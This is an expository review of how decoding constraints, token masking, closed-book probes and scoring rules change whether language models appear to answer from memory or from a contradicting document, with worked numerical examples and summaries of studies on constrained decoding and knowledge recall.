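# How decoding constraints and evaluation procedures change whether language models appear to answer from memory or from context

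## What is counted when a document contradicts a model's memory

A large language model learns facts during training, which adjusts its numerical weights so that it predicts text well. It can also get facts from a document in its prompt, which the user pastes in or software retrieves. Researchers call a disagreement between these two sources a context-memory conflict. To study how models resolve these conflicts, they mostly count answers.

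*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) includes a test item that states "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for the capital of Poland. London counts as the contextual answer, the one stated in the prompt. Warsaw counts as the parametric answer, the one the model gives from its weights (its parameters) when no document is supplied. Any other response, such as Kraków, a refusal, or a remark that the prompt seems to contain a mistake, counts as an "other" answer.

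The right answer depends on what the person wanted. Someone drafting a novel about an alternative Europe wants London, while someone who has pasted in a faulty web page probably wants Warsaw. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the added sentence makes the task ambiguous. The count therefore shows where an answer came from, but not whether that was the better source.

### How a model arrives at "London"

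Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, *z*, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into next-token probabilities that sum to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

Here T is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the most likely tokens. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it.

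Decoding is the rule for picking the next token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding, which researchers also report as "temperature 0", always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to those probabilities.

The choice can change the counts substantially, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is tested on 100 items like the one about Poland, with each city treated as a single token. On every item, it gives the contextual answer a probability of 0.45, the parametric answer 0.40, and all other tokens 0.15 together. Greedy decoding returns 100 contextual answers, while sampling returns about 45 contextual and 40 parametric. If a small change of wording moves 0.06 of probability from the contextual to the parametric answer, greedy decoding returns 100 parametric answers, while sampling returns about 39 contextual and 46 parametric. Real items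 differ from one another, so their greedy counts change less abruptly, but those counts still show only which answer is more probable and not by how much.

### From a question to a percentage

Decoding is one of seven steps between the question about Poland and a published rate, and researchers must make a choice at each one.

The researcher first asks the question without a document, in a closed-book probe, to find out what the model has memorized. If the model never learned the capital of Poland, a document that names London doesn't contradict its memory. Studies differ in how much evidence of memory they require. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), which uses the same capital-city template, keeps any question that the model answers correctly from memory. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, keep a fact only if the model gives the same answer under every rewording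 of the prompt and also rejects the contrary answer. They treat the remaining facts as a conservative lower bound on the model's beliefs.

Researchers construct the conflict mainly in two ways. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) uses entity substitution, which replaces every mention of the answer in a passage with another name. In a passage about the First World War, for example, Taiwan replaces Germany as the country on which the United States declared war in April 1917. In the most common variant, the new name is of the same type as the old one, such as a place for a place or a person for a person. The rest of the passage is unchanged and may still point to the old answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence in which London has replaced Washington D.C. as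 the American capital but the city still has the Washington Monument.

Their alternative is coherent counter-evidence. They pick a contrary answer, have a language model write a new passage supporting it, and keep the passage only if a second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, confirms that it supports the answer. One of their passages describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions a royal palace and a government website. Substitution has produced far more parametric answers than this method. The sentence about Poland is in effect a substitution with no surrounding passage.

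The prompt combines the document and the question, and may also include an instruction about which source to trust. Yu and colleagues give no such instruction. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models the same items twice, telling them once to use only the document and once to use their own knowledge.

The researcher also decides when to stop decoding. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran the Poland template on 31 models with greedy decoding and cut each response off after ten tokens. That keeps the models comparable, though Fouilhé et al. acknowledge that it does not suit reasoning models, which normally write out intermediate steps before they answer.

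The researcher must then determine the model's answer, and studies do this in different ways. Yu and colleagues let the model write a sentence. Xie and colleagues observe that a single piece of free text can contain both answers, so they make the model choose between the memory answer, the contrary answer and "Uncertain". *ConflictBank* (2024), a benchmark of such conflicts, takes the listed option with the highest probability as the answer.

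Scoring assigns the answer to one of the three classes. Yu and colleagues count a sentence that includes London as contextual. Read literally, their rule would also count "The capital is Warsaw, not London". *Context-DPO* (2024), a study of how to train models to stick to a supplied text, uses a stricter rule that excludes responses that negate the contextual answer or contain the original one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models*, use F1, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. They treat two answers as the same above 0.8 and as different below 0.2, so an answer that scores in between is neither.

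### Two formulas and a good many names

The last step turns three counts into one number. Let C be the number of contextual answers, P the number of parametric answers and O the number of other answers. Two summary rates cover most of what researchers report:

- context-following rate = C / (C + P + O)
- parametric share = P / (P + C)

The parametric share leaves out answers that match neither the model's memory nor the context. This matters more when there are many such answers, and there can be a lot. Yu and colleagues found that Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, gave the in-context city 26% of the time and the memorized one 43% of the time. The remaining 31% of its answers were neither, even though the same paper says models produce one of the two expected cities at least 80% of the time on this task. The parametric share is 43/69, or 62%, and a reader who subtracts that from 100% will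 conclude that the model followed the context 38% of the time, when the context-following rate is 26%.

The two rates can also move independently. If a change in the procedure cut parametric answers from 43% to 23% by turning the rest into gibberish, the parametric share would drop from 62% to 47% (23/49). The context-following rate would stay at 26%, because no additional answers would have come from the document.

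Even the ranking of models can depend on the formula. *ClashEval* (2024) reports results for several models on items where the model's own answer was correct and the document was wrong. GPT-4o chose the document's answer in 60.8% of cases and its own in 32.7%. For Llama-3 the figures were 52.9% and 20.8%. Llama-3 follows documents less than GPT-4o by the context-following rate, but it also relies on memory less by the parametric share (28% against 35%), which excludes other answers. Either comparison alone would mislead, because the main difference is that Llama-3 gave neither answer in about 26% of cases, against 6.5% for GPT-4o.

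The literature has no standard terms for these measures. Longpre and colleagues named P/(P+C) the memorization ratio, and many later authors kept the term. Others define rates with similar names that divide different quantities or include different items. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), a study of conflicts across languages, defines a "stubborn rate" over items where the closed-book answer was correct and the document contradicts it. It also defines a "persuasion rate" over items where the closed-book answer was wrong and the document supports the right one. The two rates do not sum to one because they cover different items. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, report a plain percentage of parametric answers.

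| Name in the source | What it divides | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization ratio | P / (P + C) | Longpre and colleagues; Xie and colleagues |
| Stubborn rate | P / (C + P + O), only where the closed-book answer was correct | *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* |
| Percentage of parametric answers | P / (C + P + O) | Paraselli and colleagues |
| Context-follow rate | C / (C + P + O) in the descriptive results; the main regression drops O | Jeripity Venkata |
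| P_c | C / (C + P + O), with the stricter rule for what enters C | *Context-DPO* |

A memorization ratio of 40% and a stubborn rate of 40% are therefore different findings, unless the models gave no other answers and the researchers selected their items in the same way.

### What such a rate can be evidence for

Neither a low parametric rate nor a high context-following rate alone shows whether a model lacks the original fact or knows it but favors the document. Fouilhé and colleagues checked recall with no conflict in the prompt and found that GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author for 0% of the books. Those models gave almost no parametric answers under conflict, but they had shown no correct recall for the document to override. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about the memorization ratio, whose lowest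 values include questions to which the model may never have known the original answer.

It is just as easy to mistake a low rate of parametric answers for missing knowledge. Paraselli and colleagues tested models that accept images as well as text, and kept only items where the model could identify the subject and recall the fact when nothing contradicted it. They then contradicted the fact in a written passage and referred to the subject either by name or by picture. On questions about which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B gave the parametric answer 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% when it showed the building. The model had already passed the recall test for these facts, so missing knowledge cannot explain the 2% rate.

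A rate measures which source the model favours under a test's particular wording, type of document and method of reading off the answer. It does not establish a general trait of the model or show how well it performs. Sun and colleagues point out that most studies use question answering over a passage and assume that the answer should come from the passage. Other tasks call for the model's own knowledge, or for a reply that gives both answers and explains the contradiction.

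The choice of test items also affects how well a measured rate predicts a model's behaviour in use. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduces 5,490 pairs of a fact-checked claim and a piece of text, most of it retrieved from the web by search engine, and compares them with two widely used artificial test sets. In one of those sets, CounterFact, the evidence in favour of a claim contradicted the closed-book answer of Llama 3.1 8B 97% of the time, as its designers intended. Conflicts were much less common in the retrieved text, and about half of it took no clear stance on the claim or was insufficient to settle it. The paper concludes that artificial sets inflate measured use of context. A rate from such a set may accurately describe how a model handles a short, clear, false statement about a well-known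 fact, but still poorly predict how a search assistant handles documents that are long, vague and mostly irrelevant.

When a paper reports that a model answers from memory 43% of the time, that figure seems to depend on both the model and the measurement procedure. Fouilhé and colleagues ran 31 models under identical conditions and found that larger ones tended to give more parametric answers. But they could also shift the outcome within a single model by tens of percentage points by changing the prompt, and they conclude that the balance is "not a stable, model-level property". Separating the two effects requires experiments that hold the model and the facts fixed and change one step of the measurement at a time. Many of the relevant experiments put no document in the prompt, so they test recall and provide only indirect evidence about conflict. Some shifts, like the flip from 100 to 0 under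 greedy decoding, follow from arithmetic and would appear with any model that had those probabilities.

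## How restricting the permitted output can change the answer

A decoding constraint forbids some outputs without changing the model's weights or the prompt. Developers use constraints to get output that other software can read, such as JSON (a text format that stores data in named fields), and researchers use them to get answers that are easy to score. A constraint can change which answer the model gives, and therefore whether that answer counts as parametric or contextual.

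### Masking one token at a time

The usual technique is token masking, which repeats four steps:

1. The model computes its next-token probabilities, as it would without a constraint.
2. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
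4. It picks a token, greedily or by sampling, and appends it to the text.

If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and A is the set of tokens allowed at this point, the masked probability is

q(v) = p(v) / α for v in A, and 0 otherwise, where α = Σ p(u) over all u in A

For a list of permitted answers, the software can find A with a prefix tree, or trie, which merges answers that begin the same way. If the list contains New York, New Delhi and Boston, the tree starts with two branches, "New" and "Boston", and "New" then splits into "York" and "Delhi". After "New", the software allows only those two tokens. After a complete name, it allows only the marker that ends the answer. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025), a study of recall without a document, built such a tree from about 3.6 million names. JSON permits infinitely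 many outputs, so the software follows a grammar instead of a list, but it masks tokens in the same way.

### Two ways a mask can reverse the result

Take the item in which the prompt puts the capital of Poland in London. Suppose the model's first token is "The" with probability 0.50, "London" with 0.28 or "Warsaw" with 0.22. "The" opens a full sentence, and those sentences end on Warsaw with probability 0.9 and on London with 0.1. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.)

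In this example, the context gives the answer as London. The model's first token is "The" with probability 0.50, "London" with 0.28 and "Warsaw" with 0.22, and after "The" it answers Warsaw 90% of the time. Without a mask, greedy decoding starts with "The" and ends on Warsaw, which is also the more likely answer overall, at 0.22 + 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.67 against 0.33 for London. A mask that allows only the two names removes "The", and rescaling gives London 0.28/0.50 = 0.56 and Warsaw 0.44. Greedy decoding now returns London. With sampling, the context-following rate rises from 33% to 56%.

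The mask shifts answers towards the context because it forbids the sentences in which the model mostly gave the answer from memory, Warsaw. If those sentences had mostly ended with London, the answer in the context, the same mask would have shifted answers towards memory.

Under greedy decoding, a mask can only change responses that it forbids. If the model's unmasked response is permitted, each of its tokens was the most probable at its step and remains so after the mask removes some alternatives. Researchers can therefore find the affected items by running the model without the mask and checking which responses the mask would have forbidden.

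In the second example, the answer in the document is New York, which is two tokens, and the answer from the model's memory is Boston, which is one. The first token is "New" with probability 0.30 and "Boston" with probability 0.10. After "New", the next token is "York" with probability 0.20. The constraint permits only these two answers.

Without a mask, the model would write New York with probability 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 and Boston with probability 0.10. One way to apply the constraint, called conditioning on the valid answers, is to sample many unconstrained responses and keep only these two answers. New York would then make up 0.06/0.16 = 37.5% of the remaining responses.

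Step-by-step masking first keeps only "New" and "Boston" and rescales their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. After "New" it allows only "York", whose probability rises from 0.20 to 1. The model therefore answers New York 75% of the time and Boston, the parametric answer, 25% of the time, whereas conditioning would give Boston 62.5%. The results differ because much of the probability of "New" came from New Jersey, New Orleans and other names that the list forbids, and masking shifts all of it to New York.

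*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a theoretical paper on grammar-constrained decoding, proves that the two methods give the same next-token probabilities exactly when every permitted token has the same chance of leading to a valid output if the model continues freely. Here those chances are 0.20 for "New" and 1 for "Boston". In a conflict test, this condition is likely to fail when only one of the two answers starts with a common word.

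The two reversals have different causes. In the Poland example, discarding invalid responses would also have given London 56%, because the list excluded full sentences. Better sampling would fix the second example, but the Poland example needs a list that includes full-sentence answers.

### Feasible mass and the projection account

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) defines the feasible mass, α, as the total probability that the unconstrained model gives to the tokens the constraint permits. α is 0.50 in the Poland example. In the New York example, it is 0.40 at the first step and 0.20 after "New".

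Their March 2026 paper describes masking as a projection, in the sense of finding the nearest point that satisfies a condition. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Among all the distributions that give forbidden tokens zero probability, the masked one is the closest to the model's own, and its distance is

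KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)) = log(1/α)

Using natural logarithms, the distance is 0.69 for a mask that leaves half of the probability in place and 4.6 for one that leaves 1%. Reddy and colleagues add up these distances over each output, average the totals over the outputs that masking produces, and call the result the "projection tax".

The nearest distribution at each step need not be the nearest one for whole answers. In the New York example, step-by-step masking has a total distance of 2.12, while conditioning on the two valid answers has log(1/0.16) = 1.83. The reason is visible in the formula for a complete permitted answer y of T tokens:

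q(y) = p(y) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

For New York this gives 0.06/(0.40 × 0.20) = 0.75, and for Boston 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. The divisors differ, so the ratio between the two answers changes. Reddy and colleagues write that masking pushes the model toward beginnings that are easy to keep valid. Their formula seems to imply the reverse for any two permitted answers, because the one whose path has the lower feasible mass gets the larger boost, as New York does here.

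A low feasible mass also doesn't show which source gained. If a format forces every response to start with a brace that the model would write 1% of the time, the 0.01 appears in both divisors and cancels out. The brace may still affect the answer, because the model predicts later tokens from earlier ones and may favour a different city inside JSON than in prose. This effect depends on the model, and only an experiment can measure it.

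### What each kind of constraint can exclude

Most of the effects on conflict tests described here are deduced from how constraints work. The measurements come from tasks without a contradicting document, mainly mathematics.

Restricting a model to a list of permitted answers can determine the result in advance. If the list contains only London, the city given in the context, the context-following rate is 100% whatever the model has memorized. If the list also contains the memorized city, the model can give either one, but it can't refuse, point out a mistake in the prompt, or give any other answer. Restricting the output to option letters has the same effect, so the model can object only if one of the options expresses the objection.

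A list of permitted answers can also leave out the wording a model prefers. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested this on film reviews. They asked four models to label each review "Positive" or "Negative" but masked both words and allowed only substitutes, such as "Good" and "Enjoyable" or "Bad" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. A mask that allowed only the two requested labels had almost no effect, presumably because the models were already using them. In a conflict test, a list with "Holland" but not "the Netherlands" could similarly make a model less likely to give one source's answer.

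Requiring the model to copy its answer from the document favours the contextual answer most strongly. Longpre and colleagues' substitution study includes one model that can only answer with a span of the passage. After a complete substitution, that model cannot return the original name, so its parametric share must be zero regardless of what it remembers. It can still give the original answer if the substitution missed an alternative name for it.

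*STOC-TOT* (2024), a method for questions that draw on several pieces of evidence, has a looser rule that allows only words from the question and the evidence. This excludes Warsaw if neither mentions it, but the model can still combine allowed words into names that no document contains. Outsiders cannot alter the decoding of closed models such as GPT, so for these the method puts the rule in the prompt, where it is not a decoding constraint because the model can ignore it.

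A decoding rule can also favor copying without requiring it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles, code and random strings exactly. When a model made an error mid-passage, the correct token had typically scored just below a plausible alternative. Their add-on, CopyGen, proposes the next stretch of the source text and adjusts the scores of its tokens in close cases. It raised the rate of exact copies by about 35% in relative terms. Such an adjustment would probably also help the answer given in the context when a remembered answer has a similar score, but none of their tasks includes a conflict between context and memory.

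JSON and other grammars allow answers from either memory or the document if the answer field accepts any text, but they prevent the model from commenting on the document unless the format has a field for that. The field names can also steer the answer, because the software forces them into the output and the model then continues from them. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, changed a field name from "steps" to a full instruction to solve the problem step by step, leaving the prompt and output structure unchanged. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 81% to 89%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 61% to 48%. A field called "capital_according_to_document" would plausibly pull answers toward the document, but the size of the effect is hard to guess because Le's models responded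 so differently.

Prefilling a response, where the software writes the first words, is the same operation as applying a mask that permits only one token at each of those steps. The opening "According to the passage, the capital is" should favour London, while "In reality, the capital is" should favour Warsaw. In the nearest measurement, again from mathematics, Nguyen and colleagues forced responses to begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally raised accuracy but lowered it by 6.6 points for one model on competition problems.

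A short length limit can cut off the end of a response. The ten-token cutoff that Fouilhé and colleagues used would keep "London" but could lose "but the real capital is Warsaw" after it. A response that hasn't named either city by the cutoff counts as "other". A limit can therefore favour whichever source's answer the model tends to give first. It also leaves less room for reasoning, which matters more for mathematics than for recalling a capital.

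### Whether constraints make answers worse

Researchers disagree about whether masking itself lowers accuracy. Reddy and colleagues argue that it does, using the example of the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81. When a model had to reply immediately with a JSON object containing only the answer, it wrote 27 instead of the correct answer, 14. The feasible mass, which is the total probability the model gave to permitted tokens before masking, stayed below 0.53 at every step and was close to zero for the first tokens. When the model could write an unconstrained draft before the JSON, it answered 14 with near certainty. Across six models and four datasets, adding a draft raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%.

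That improvement does not isolate the effect of the mask, because the draft also gives the model space to work through the problem. Dividing 81 by 3 and stopping there gives the wrong answer, 27.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They gave models the same prompt, which asked for a format such as JSON or XML, once with a mask enforcing it and once without. Across six open-weight models and three reasoning benchmarks, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format. The loss was already present without the mask in 36 of those and appeared only with the mask in the other three.

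Some results differ greatly from the averages. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics problems with an XML mask, but only about 3 when the prompt requested XML without a mask. With the mask, it began filling the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Nemotron3-nano, by contrast, lost 25 points when the prompt asked for LaTeX, a typesetting format, without a mask, and only 4 when a mask was added. Three newer closed models, including GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or nothing on average from the format request alone.

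*When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for masking. Three small models solved 77% to 85% of the GSM8K problems when they could answer freely. Under a JSON mask, Llama 3.1-8B produced a correct and valid answer 52% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 33% and Gemma 2-9B 15%. More than half of Gemma's outputs were exact duplicates. But the prompt in this condition never mentioned JSON. Lee and colleagues didn't test masking without asking for the format, because it produced incoherent output. The two papers are compatible because a mask is fairly harmless when the prompt has already asked for the format, but can be destructive when it hasn't.

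In an October 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that masking does not hurt when the prompt and expected format stay the same. They distinguish three kinds of constraint. Format constraints enforce a structure such as JSON. Validity constraints also rule out answers that cannot be right, for example by requiring a whole number. Reasoning constraints dictate part of the reasoning that leads to the answer, as the forced opening above does.

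Some of the largest gains come mostly from making responses readable to the scoring software. Gemma2-9B went from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K when a mask enforced the JSON format and also required the answer to be a non-negative whole number. Without a mask, the software could read only 0.2% of its responses, and with the format constraint alone it could read all of them. The paper counts JSON inside a Markdown code fence (a pair of markers that display text as code) as a failure. Galeone and colleagues found that Gemma also added these fences in their tests, where none of its responses to a plain JSON request was valid, although 88% contained the right answer. In a conflict test, unreadable responses would count as other answers, so a mask could greatly raise the context-following rate without changing which source the model favours. It would affect the parametric share less.

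Validity constraints improved scores more consistently than format constraints. On a task that involves joining the last letters of four names, Llama3-8B scored 53.6% with the format constraint alone and 71.0% when the output also had to be exactly four letters long. In one example from the paper, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". With the four-letter constraint, the answer was "oyaa". Here the constraint supplies information about the answer. A conflict test could accidentally do the same, for example by imposing a four-letter limit that only the contextual answer meets, and not the parametric one.

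Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the constraint permits that answer and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. The proof uses the formula for q(y) above, which divides p(y) by a product of probabilities. That product is never more than one, so q(y) is at least p(y).

The theorem is correct, but its guarantee has two limits for a conflict test. First, it applies to one exact sequence of tokens, not to every wording of an answer. In the Poland example, the probability of the bare word "Warsaw" rises from 0.22 to 0.44, but the probability of getting Warsaw in any wording falls from 0.67 to 0.44. Second, it applies to each answer separately, so it doesn't guarantee that the answers keep their order. In the New York example, both answers become more probable, with New York rising from 0.06 to 0.75 and Boston from 0.10 to 0.25,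 but their order reverses. A conflict rate depends on which answer is more probable, so a mask can satisfy the theorem and still change the finding.

### A test on altered knowledge graphs

Dell'Oro's *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, a master's thesis from Milan for the academic year 2025–26, comes closer to testing a constraint when the context contradicts the model's memory. Knowledge graphs store facts as links between named things. Dell'Oro starts from 1,462 questions, each with its own graph, and replaces the correct answer throughout the graph. The replacements come in four grades. In the instructions' example for people's names, Benjamin Franklin becomes "Thomas Washington" (slight), "Yi Zhou" (significant) or "Benjamjam Franklerford" (comical). The fourth grade replaces most names with a meaningless string of eight characters.

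Dell'Oro compared three ways of finding relevant facts in the graph. Graph Constrained Reasoning (GCR) stores the paths that lead from the subject of the question in a prefix tree, and masks a small model's output so that it can write only paths from that tree. In Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), a small model proposes types of link without a mask, and software then looks for matching paths. Think on Graph (ToG) has a language model explore the graph step by step. With GPT-4.1-nano, ToG found no path for more than three quarters of the questions, so the useful comparison is between GCR and RoG.

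For both methods, GPT-4.1-nano then read the paths and wrote the final answer. The table covers questions that the model had answered correctly without the graph and for which the method had found at least one path to the altered answer. The parametric shares are calculated from the thesis's percentages.

| Replacement | GCR: altered / original answer | RoG: altered / original answer | Parametric share: GCR / RoG |
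|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 72% / 11% | 57% / 26% | 13% / 31% |
| Significant | 59% / 13% | 46% / 24% | 18% / 34% |
| Comical | 69% / 12% | 50% / 31% | 15% / 38% |
| Meaningless string | 28% / 28% | 8% / 50% | 50% / 86% |

In every row, the final answers follow the graph more often with GCR. The two methods give other answers at nearly the same rates, so the difference reflects a shift from the original answer to the altered one. Results for the larger GPT-4.1 differ in the same direction, but they cover only 86 questions.

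The comparison between GCR and RoG does not isolate the effect of the mask. GCR applies the mask only when searching for paths, and GPT-4.1-nano writes the final answer freely in both methods. GCR also supplies ten paths, while RoG supplies the matches for up to three proposed types of path, and more of GCR's paths are correct. GCR's final prompt ends with the instruction to answer "based solely on the reasoning paths", whereas RoG's gives that instruction first, followed by the paths and the question. Any of these differences could make the altered answer more prominent.

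The thesis's figures are mostly consistent with one another. GCR's headline advantage of about 15 percentage points includes the unaltered graphs, and on the altered graphs alone the average is about 18 points. However, the text gives 885 wrong answers in the test without a graph, while the reported error rate of 42% implies about 614. Dell'Oro also inspected 100 of those wrong answers and judged 44 to be correct, so the test failed to count many facts the model could recall.

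The mask operates during the path search, which the thesis measured separately. The prefix tree guarantees that all of GCR's paths exist in the graph, while 16% of RoG's proposals match nothing in it. But the share of GCR's paths that lead to the right answer fell from 67% on the original graphs to 59% on graphs with meaningless strings as names. RoG's share stayed at 49%, because its small model writes only types of link and is never given the altered names. Although the mask had removed the original answers from the permitted paths, GCR's small model chose the path to the altered answer less often when its name was meaningless.

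There is little other direct evidence. *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Uğur, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2025) compared three masking programs on questions about Turkish legal texts, gave the models retrieved documents, and checked whether they cited the right document identifiers. Without worked examples in the prompt, false citation rates were 0.5% to 0.7% for Qwen2.5-72B and about 3% for Llama-3.3-70B across the three programs. The experiment did not include a run without a mask or a document that contradicted the model's memory. A direct test would need both, with the same model and prompt throughout, and would count the unmasked responses that the mask would have forbidden.

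## How the closed-book test decides what a model knows

The closed-book test, in which the model answers a question without a document, can miss a fact the model has stored if the model words the answer unexpectedly or fails to produce it. The test can also count a correct guess as knowledge. Either error changes which questions go into the conflict test, and that can change the result.

### A higher score from the same weights

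*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, a September 2025 paper by Rajaa El Hamdani and colleagues, measures how much a closed-book score depends on decoding. A model may know an answer but write it in a form that the scoring software rejects. Asked who owns a station on the Paris metro, a model might write "RATP Group" when the reference answer is "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)". Exact matching would mark this wrong. Approximate matching can even score the wrong answer "Paris" higher than "RATP Group", because "Paris" is closer to the reference when compared character by character.

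The paper introduces YAGO-QA, a set of 19,137 questions built from YAGO, a cleaned-up part of the public database Wikidata. YAGO stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as a book, "author" and a person. El Hamdani and colleagues chose 50 relations, sampled up to 400 subjects for each, and turned the facts into questions with fixed templates such as "Where did [name] die?" They also used KAMEL, an older set of 12,200 questions on 122 relations, many of them specialized, such as a singer's voice type or a person's cause of death. They tested 11 open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters.

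Their method has three steps:

1. A retriever looks up the question's relation in the database and collects every object it has there. For a question about who wrote a book, it collects all the authors.
2. Software arranges these candidates in a prefix tree, with one official name for each, taken from Wikipedia's page titles.
3. The model answers under a mask that allows only names from the tree. After each name it can stop, or write a separator and add another name.

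The comparison is ordinary decoding without a mask. The prompts give examples and ask for the answer alone, with no extra text.

About a third of the YAGO-QA questions have more than one correct answer, so the score compares sets of names. If G is the set of names that the model gave and T is the set of correct ones, then

precision P = |G ∩ T| / |G|, recall R = |G ∩ T| / |T|, F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

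In the paper's illustration, a model asked for Lionel Messi's teams lists Inter Miami, Paris Saint-Germain, Barcelona and the Spanish national team. The correct set has Argentina in place of Spain, so precision, recall and F1 are all 3/4. This F1 counts whole names, whereas the F1 that Zhou and colleagues use measures word overlap. El Hamdani and colleagues average over relations, so a relation with few questions counts as much as one with many.

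The mask raised every model's F1 score on both sets. On KAMEL, Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 8.7 to 32.0 out of 100. The table gives the YAGO-QA results for two models, including a variant in which all questions shared one list of about 3.6 million names.

| Model | No mask | One list for all questions | List for the question's relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |
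| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |

With a mask built from the relation's own list, the 8B model scored slightly higher than the 70B model did without a mask. El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that models hold much more parametric knowledge than ordinary decoding suggests.

### What the list of candidates gives away

Some of the gain may be hidden knowledge in that sense, but the list also contains information about the answer. It always includes the correct name and rules out every name of the wrong kind. This helps most when a relation has few possible objects, such as voice type. On KAMEL's questions about voice types, the 70B model's F1 rose from 0 to 45.3. If the list had ten voice types, a model that knew nothing about the singer would still be right one time in ten by guessing.

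The single long list roughly separates the two effects, since it restricts the model to official names without pointing to any relation. With that list alone, the 70B model gained 3.5 of its 13.7 points, and the 8B model gained 8.3 of its 12.2. The remaining 10.2 and 3.9 points appeared only when the retriever narrowed the list to the right relation. So roughly three quarters of the larger model's total improvement depended on information from the database.

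This split is approximate. With millions of permitted names, almost any opening word begins one of them, and step-by-step masking can then force the model to finish a name it would not otherwise have completed. This is less likely with a shorter list, so some of the 10.2 points may reflect knowledge that the model had stored but did not produce with the long list.

Some of the points from the long list come from scoring rather than from facts that the model had failed to express. One of the paper's examples asks who manufactured the Delta rockets, a question with four correct answers. Without a mask, the model responded with a sentence that included three of them and added Lockheed Martin. That response would score zero because it matches no reference name exactly. With the mask, the model answered only "McDonnell Douglas", which has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/4 and an F1 of 0.4. The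 score went up even though the second response contained less correct information.

Precision and recall show the same thing on a larger scale. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the mask raised precision on YAGO-QA from 9.1 to 22.5 but recall only from 15.6 to 17.6. It mostly removed wrong or unmatchable text and added few correct names. For Llama-3.1-70B, recall rose from 31.9 to 42.6, so the mask did bring out correct names that the scoring had previously missed. The two smallest models, with 135 and 360 million parameters, reached only 2.5 and 3.8, less than the 5.1 from always giving the most common answer for the relation.

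In another example, the mask changed the meaning of the answer, not just its wording. Asked for the language of the Indian television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, the model answered "Punjabi" without the mask and "Hindi", the reference answer, with it. Under greedy decoding, a mask can change only a response that it forbids. If decoding was greedy here, the list must have lacked "Punjabi" in the form the model was starting to write, and greedy decoding then reached "Hindi" among the remaining answers. The model gave the right answer only after the list had excluded its first choice, which is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct answer under an unexpected name.

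The difference would matter in a conflict test, where the document must contradict the model's parametric answer. If a document states that the series is in Hindi, it contradicts the answer from the unmasked probe but agrees with the one from the masked probe. Under the masked probe, the item therefore does not belong in the test.

El Hamdani and colleagues also listed the candidates in the prompt without using the mask. Llama-3.1-8B then had an F1 of 32.5, almost the same as its 33.0 with the mask, and a higher recall (39.6 against 33.3). Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar pattern. This suggests that much of the gain for these models comes from having the candidates, whether through a list or a mask. Smaller models did not benefit from the list. SmolLM2-1.7B scored 4.3 with the list, 14.6 with the mask and 8.0 with neither.

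The paper may be comparing scores on different sets of questions, though. The comparison is supposed to cover only relations whose candidates fit in the prompt, which leaves 3,711 questions for most of the models. But for every model except Phi-3.5-mini, the scores with the mask and with ordinary decoding are identical to the scores on the full set of 19,137.

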